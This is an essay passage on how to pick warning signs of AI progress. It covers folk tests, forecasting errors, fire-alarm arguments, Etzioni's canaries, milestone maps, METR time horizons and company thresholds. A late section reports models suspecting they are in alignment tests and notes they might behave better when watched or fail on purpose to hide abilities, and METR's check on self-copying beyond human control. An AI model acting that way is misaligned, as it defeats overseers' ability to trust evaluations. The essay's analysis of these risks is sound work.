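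A better defence is that the tests were more informative together than separately. Deep Blue and JAPE, the riddle program, succeeded in the same year, but neither could have done the other's task. But between 2020 and 2025, general language models did well on Winograd schemas without special training, explained jokes, solved false-belief stories, beat the average person on tests of emotional intelligence and passed for human. These models all used the same general method, pre-training on huge amounts of text, and the later ones were also trained to follow instructions.

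Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of five tests has a 20% chance of being passed within a few years if researchers need a separate trick for each, and a 70% chance if one general method is improving quickly. One pass is 3.5 times as likely if there is a general method, which is modest evidence for one. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five are passed is 16.8% with a general method and 0.032% without one, so five passes are 525 times as likely if there is a general method.

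The real ratio was lower, because the tests are not independent. All five can be set in writing, so a method that was good only with text could pass them all. Passing all five was strong evidence that one method worked for almost anything people do with words, but much weaker evidence about cooking or running a company. Even so, people could learn a lot from these informal tests together that they could not have learned from any one of them.

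Nostalgebraist thought that nobody could predict which ability would appear next, but that making a model larger helped with nearly every task and almost never hurt. Progress would have seemed erratic and surprising to someone who watched only for jokes, or only for arithmetic, but fairly steady to someone who counted how many different tasks were improving.

### Failure, success and bad forecasts

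People wrongly took a machine's success on these tests as proof that it understood, and its failure as proof that success was a long way off.

The first mistake mostly affected forecasts made before about 1973. The founders of AI had programs that proved theorems and played draughts, and they expected the rest of intelligence to follow. Muehlhauser quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1962 that machines would start an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

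Researchers noticed these errors and became cautious. In 1977 McCarthy said that success would take "five to 500 years". Muehlhauser finds that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility. Their caution was understandable, but it made underestimating progress seem sensible.

A failure is usually good evidence about what a machine can do today, but much weaker evidence about what machines will do next year, because people judge how far off a solution is by how hard the problem feels with the tools they have. As Yudkowsky points out, not knowing how to do something feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. Karpathy wrote his gloomy post nine days after researchers had presented the network that transformed his field.

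Even nostalgebraist made this mistake. He refused to bet that GPT-4 would fail at Morse code, since neither result would mean much. But he correctly observed that nobody knew how to use language models well, and he assumed that this would last. He predicted that for at least a year businesses would use GPT-4 for roughly the same work as GPT-3, and in roughly the same amounts. He added that either he or OpenAI, which expected dramatic revenue growth, would be wrong. OpenAI's revenue did grow dramatically.

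Treating a failed test as proof that a capability was far off has made forecasts worse overall than the opposite mistake has. Good's error was as large as any, but he was one of a small group of enthusiasts, and their colleagues soon stopped believing such dates. The later errors came from surveys of hundreds of researchers and from forecasters with excellent records, who were years or decades too late on essays and mathematics. Musk's date for superhuman AI is one exception, and in robotics a long record of failure has so far been a fairly good guide. But in April 2022, forecasters who were impressed by PaLM began moving their date for a weakly general system from the 2040s to the 2020s. They ended up with better forecasts than people who waited for proof that PaLM understood the joke about the whale, which it may not have.

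## Choosing better warning signs

A forecaster impressed by PaLM could easily change a predicted date, but a government or company that acts on a warning sign has to spend money, delay a product or pass a law. It therefore needs to know when a sign justifies such a step.

Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of arriving within five years, and would do 50 units of damage to a country that hadn't prepared but none to one that had. If preparing costs 1 unit, the country should start now, because the expected damage is 5 units. If preparing costs 20 units, it is worth the money only once the chance passes 40% (20 ÷ 50). To raise its estimate from 10% to 40%, the country would need a sign that is six times as likely to appear if the danger is coming as if it isn't. Warning signs are therefore most useful for expensive steps, such as halting the release of a product. Research and planning are often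 cheap enough to begin without one.

### Smoke under the door

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued against waiting for a clear sign before working on AI safety. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. Of eight groups made up of three real participants, five did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough. The usual explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so each person acts calm and takes the others' calm as a sign of safety.

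Yudkowsky thinks fire alarms work because everyone knows that everyone else has heard them, so nobody is embarrassed to leave, even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. He claimed that AI would never have a similar alarm, because people could argue about every result and "no possible sign short of actual AGI" would settle the matter.

He listed three things that leading researchers had said would convince them AGI was near. They would have to see how to build it with their current tools, stop finding their own work difficult, or be very impressed by how smart an AI seemed, for instance in conversation. He expected the first two to come too late, because work at the frontier always feels difficult and most researchers don't know what the leading project knows. Even the leaders can be wrong. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction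 in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

Yudkowsky treated the third condition, an AI that seems smart in conversation, as AGI itself. This was a mistake, because ChatGPT impressed millions of people years before AI could do most jobs. But he was right that such a sign would not make people agree. One reader commented under his essay that ChatGPT seemed pretty smart in conversation, and asked whether it was already an AGI or the reader's perception was wrong.

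Grace (2021) doubts that even fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm also rang, and people surrounded by calm actors still stayed in their seats. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions and left readily when a person in a vest told them to go. Grace suggests that alarms get people out of buildings because they wake people up, make an unbearable noise, and give people an excuse to leave that doesn't depend on their own judgement. In schools and dormitories, an authority has also decided in advance that everyone must go.

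Grace also doubts that people need one decisive moment. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for the theory that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries then banned them. But smaller groups had already been worried enough to investigate. Grace expects concern about AI to grow similarly, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early. She thinks fear of looking foolish will make this slower than it should be.

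Her most useful point is that people build fire alarms. They decide how much smoke should set off the siren and when everyone must leave long before there is a fire, when proposing a cautious rule doesn't make them look frightened. An AI result can work the same way. Yudkowsky's prediction of endless disagreement has held up well, and people may disagree about what a result proves. But that matters less if an institution has already decided how to respond and someone has the authority to act.

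### Etzioni's canaries

In early 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed four "canaries" for AI in MIT Technology Review. The name refers to the birds coal miners used to take underground because poisonous gas affected canaries before people. Etzioni explained in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020) that he was tired of speculation about whether superintelligence was five years or many decades away, and wanted something people could observe.

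He excluded victories in games because he thought the programmers deserved the credit. He also excluded the full Turing test because he thought a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence. The verdicts in the table are estimates.

| Canary | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Formulate its own learning problems, including what to learn and how to measure success | Partly, usually after a person has set the goal |
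| Drive as well as a person, even in unusual situations | In parts of some cities |
| Do a doctor's whole job, including interviewing patients and consulting colleagues | Partly |
| Hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic | Yes, for several years |

Etzioni found the first canary the most interesting. He compared machine learning to baby penguins eating fish their parents caught. People choose the problem, prepare the data and define success, and the machine only finds statistical patterns. AI agents now do much of this preparation themselves, but they are weak at deciding what is worth measuring. When the evaluation group METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

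The conversation canary was a limited version of the Turing test, and Etzioni tried it on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. He told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa couldn't answer. He concluded that AI that couldn't work out what "it" meant was hardly about to take over the world. But a few months earlier, researchers at his institute had reported a score of 90.1% on Winograd schemas, which test this ability. Alexa was a household product and a poor guide to what the best AI could do.

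*Response to Oren Etzioni*, a paragraph-by-paragraph reply to his article, accepts most of his canaries as good signs but disputes his claim that once one collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do. The reply argues that if an AI can do a doctor's whole job, human-level AI is probably close, and preparing for it may take many years. It compares his plan to refusing to fund disease control until a local epidemic has started to spread.

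Etzioni also argued that planning for very unlikely disasters is like Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is worthwhile, however unlikely God's existence, because the punishment for disbelief would be infinite. According to the reply, people wear seatbelts and insure their houses against risks less likely than the early arrival of human-level AI. The reply has the better argument, because the case for modest preparation needs only a moderate probability and a large but finite loss.

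One reader of the reply objects that knowing which kinds of AI are easiest to make safe helps only if researchers find out long before AGI is near. Another thinks a Turing test run by an expert in trick questions is better than Winograd schemas, because the schemas' fixed format makes it easy to design a system specifically to pass them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

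A harder Turing test would not have solved the problem, though. The philosopher John Etchemendy, like Marcus, objected that the test measures gullibility. Etzioni agreed and said he would start with the full SAT, including the essays, and move on to small talk only if the machine did well. By 2025 a leading language model could do well on the SAT and make small talk, but it still could not do most people's jobs.

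Etzioni had said that dangerous AI might be decades or even centuries away if his warning signs, which he called canaries, did not appear. Within about three years, one of them had appeared: chatbots could discuss almost any subject. No government or company had a plan that depended on that sign, so its appearance triggered no response.

### A map of milestones

Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone liked Etzioni's idea but wanted a more systematic way to choose the signs. The method that Cremer and Whittlestone, in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, proposed in 2020 starts from an event that people want to be warned about and has three steps:

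1. Experts name the milestones on the way to the event. The organisers ask them only about what they know well. Machine learning researchers describe the limits of the methods they use every day, for example, and psychologists name human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation becomes a milestone.
2. The experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely.
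3. They pick out the milestones with the most outgoing arrows. These are the canaries, because progress on them should unlock progress in many other areas.

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) added in *Artificial Canaries* that a canary can be a bottleneck, a milestone that offers the only route to something important.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried out part of the method on "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They interviewed 25 experts, including nine in machine learning, three philosophers and a specialist in animal cognition. They asked, among other things, what deep learning would never be able to do, and derived 34 milestones from the answers, ranging from grammar to conscious perception. They drew the arrows between the milestones themselves, so their map illustrates the method and does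 not show how the experts thought the milestones were connected.

One of their canaries was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can find, reuse and update. On their map, one arrow leads to it and five lead away:

- **From compact representations to flexible memory:** a system can't store everything it perceives in full detail, so it must first learn to compress it.
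- **From flexible memory to reinterpretation:** to see old information in a new light, a system must retrieve it and change it.
- **From flexible memory to learning from changing data, and to continual learning:** in both cases, the system has to correct what it has stored as new data arrive.
- **From flexible memory to acting where rewards come late:** the system must remember what it did long enough to learn which actions paid off.
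- **From flexible memory to analogy:** the system must recall an earlier case to compare it with a new one.

A breakthrough in memory should therefore be an early sign of progress on five other abilities. But language models became much better at analogies and long tasks without one. Their weights usually stay fixed while people use them. During a long project, an agent can remember things by writing notes to a file and reading them later, which is a cruder solution than the experts had in mind and one that the map left out.

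Another canary was symbol-like representation, which Cremer and Whittlestone expected to underlie both grammar and mathematical reasoning. Models have become excellent at both, but researchers still disagree about whether anything inside them works like a symbol. Symbol-like representation therefore can't serve as a warning sign, because nobody can tell when models have achieved it.

The method still improves on a list drawn up by intuition, because people must write down why they expect one achievement to lead to another, and others can check their reasons. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that there may be little time between a canary and what follows it, and that a good map could help researchers reach the dangerous capability sooner. They suggest a low threshold for calling something a canary because they would rather have some false alarms than miss an important change.

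### Tasks measured in human hours

One of the most widely used signs of progress today is METR's time horizon, which measures AI by how long its tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent should complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits the same kind of curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index uses:

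$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work on its own. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. An agent's even chance of success at its horizon is an average across tasks, and its chance on a particular task of that length may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

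| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About a working week |

The last figure comes from a newer set of tasks, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole record and 131 days since 2023. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months in November, a rate at which it would grow tenfold in a year.

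Forecasters have done better with this measure than with folk tests, though they still guess too low. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year and gave an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had already made her forecast look "much too conservative", as Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By November the horizon had reached a working week, or about 40 hours, which was the top of her range but less than twice her prediction.

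The measure has serious weaknesses for long tasks, where it matters most. METR warned that its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and many of the human times for long tasks were guesses. In a March note, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in the human times could cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a cut as large as 60% or no cut at all.

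ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could put horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is reassuring for a warning sign, because if a horizon measured at 40 hours is really only 17, it will still reach 40 in a little over four months at the current rate.

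Equal steps on the scale may not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

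A 50% success rate is also too low for work in which a mistake could do serious harm. A January note by METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths. Faulty tasks would have to make up less than 1% of them, or even a perfect model would seem to fail too often.

The most important doubt is about what the tasks leave out. METR's original tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models most easily on problems of this kind. Its November update added more open-ended work, such as designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, and models did worse than people on both. The update's full title states that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities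 are improving rapidly*).

### Thresholds, shares and revenue

AI companies' safety frameworks come closest to Grace's picture of an alarm that people build in advance. They name dangerous capabilities and state what the company will do when a model reaches them. One threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, applies to any model that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, whether or not the model understands biology. OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before it releases such a model.

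In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against misuse for weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. Anthropic acted on this ambiguous evidence because of a rule it had written earlier, whereas Yudkowsky had expected such evidence to keep people from acting.

Companies also use time horizons to judge risk. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered whether the model might automate AI research or copy itself and operate beyond human control. It concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, partly because its horizon fit the existing trend. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. Companies also write their own thresholds, decide when a model has reached them and can change them later, so they have a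 lot of control over the warning signs that are supposed to restrain them.

Anthropic has also tried to measure the automation of AI research directly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. This measure is much closer to the actual concern than any exam or conversation. But Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and the share of work Claude led doesn't show how much it sped that work up. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November that suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The share also rose so much in six months that anyone who waits for the next report would have little time to respond.

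New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The act doesn't rely on any test of understanding. Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, but it is easy to check, and a company can't dispute it by redefining intelligence. Incident reports are evidence of real harm or danger, but they arrive only after something has gone wrong.

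### Seven questions to ask of a sign

Anyone choosing a warning sign should first ask how it could lead to the harm. Etzioni's trophy question had no clear connection to a takeover by AI. Cremer and Whittlestone's arrows are useful because people have to state the connection to draw them. A sign should also have a graded scale. Cotra could see within two months that her forecast was failing because it used one.

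Testers also have to report which system they tested and how they tried to draw out its abilities, since Etzioni could have reached a different conclusion by testing a better system than Alexa. A warning sign must appear early enough for people to respond. A company can delay a release in a day, but a legislature may need years to pass a law.

False alarms are the hardest part to estimate. Yudkowsky remarked that we could learn how reliably a victory at Go predicts AGI if we had watched "a thousand Earths". Narrower dangers are easier to study, because researchers can give people a difficult task with and without a model's help and find out how often a model's high test score goes with a real increase in what people can do.

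People will also train systems to do well on any famous test, so a good sign has to remain informative despite that training, for instance by using private questions or measuring real work. Finally, someone has to agree in advance to act when the sign appears. Yudkowsky, borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, imagines learning that aliens will land in thirty years. He argues that anyone who proposes to wait should have a schedule of what work will begin and when.

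The table applies these questions to one concern, that AI will take over most AI research.

| Question | Five-minute Turing test | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a causal link? | Weak, since a researcher needn't pass for human | Strong for programming, weaker for choosing what to study |
| Is the scale graded? | Partly, but the score depends on the judges and human witnesses | Yes, although equal steps aren't equally hard |
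| Do testers state how they elicited the result? | Yes, in the best studies | Yes |
| Is there enough lead time? | Unclear, since a pass has no known relation to research ability | Months, if the trend continues |
| Is the false-alarm rate known? | Not exactly, but Eugene Goostman shows that false alarms happen | No |
| Does it resist training on the test? | Poorly, since a prompt alone can double the score | Partly, since some tasks are private but developers train on similar ones |
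| Has anyone agreed on a response? | No | Only through some company frameworks |

The time horizon is the better warning sign for this concern, but it should be used alongside other measures. If horizons rise while the share of research that AI leads stays flat, the tasks used to measure horizons are probably missing something important. If both rise, as they did in 2026, the case for expensive precautions is much stronger.

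### Models that suspect a test

All of these measures assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, which is becoming harder to take for granted. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence that it is safe. A model could also fail on purpose to hide an ability, as a machine in Turing's game might do with arithmetic, though suspicion alone doesn't prove that a model is hiding anything. A model can't easily fake success at a difficult task, so high scores on dangerous capabilities are more trustworthy than low ones, provided testers have checked for cheating.

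### When conversation is the danger

How useful a warning sign is depends on the danger. Skill at conversation is weak evidence of whether AI can do research, but a program needs that skill to cheat people out of their money by talking to them.

Cremer and Whittlestone consider a similar case, the manipulation of voters, and suggest asking the people who run online influence campaigns what limits them. They might plausibly answer that targets stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. If so, bots that converse better would remove that limit and make the campaigns cheaper to run, so progress in conversational skill would be a warning sign for elections.

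The Turing test does much better on the seven questions when judged by this concern. The causal link is direct, and the judges' lack of training is no longer a flaw. A prompt that doubles a model's score is part of the danger, since a fraudster can write one too. GPT-4.5's pass was good evidence that people could no longer tell from a stranger's messages whether a person had written them.

Etzioni saw this danger in 2020. In the interview where he discussed his canaries, he described criminals who had faked a boss's voice to get an employee to transfer money. Conversation by voice was still a useful sign in 2025, because listeners could usually tell that the voice systems in Li and Gao's experiment were machines. A bank could repeat such a test every few months on the best systems available. It could also decide now to stop accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity well before those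 systems pass for human as often as real people do.
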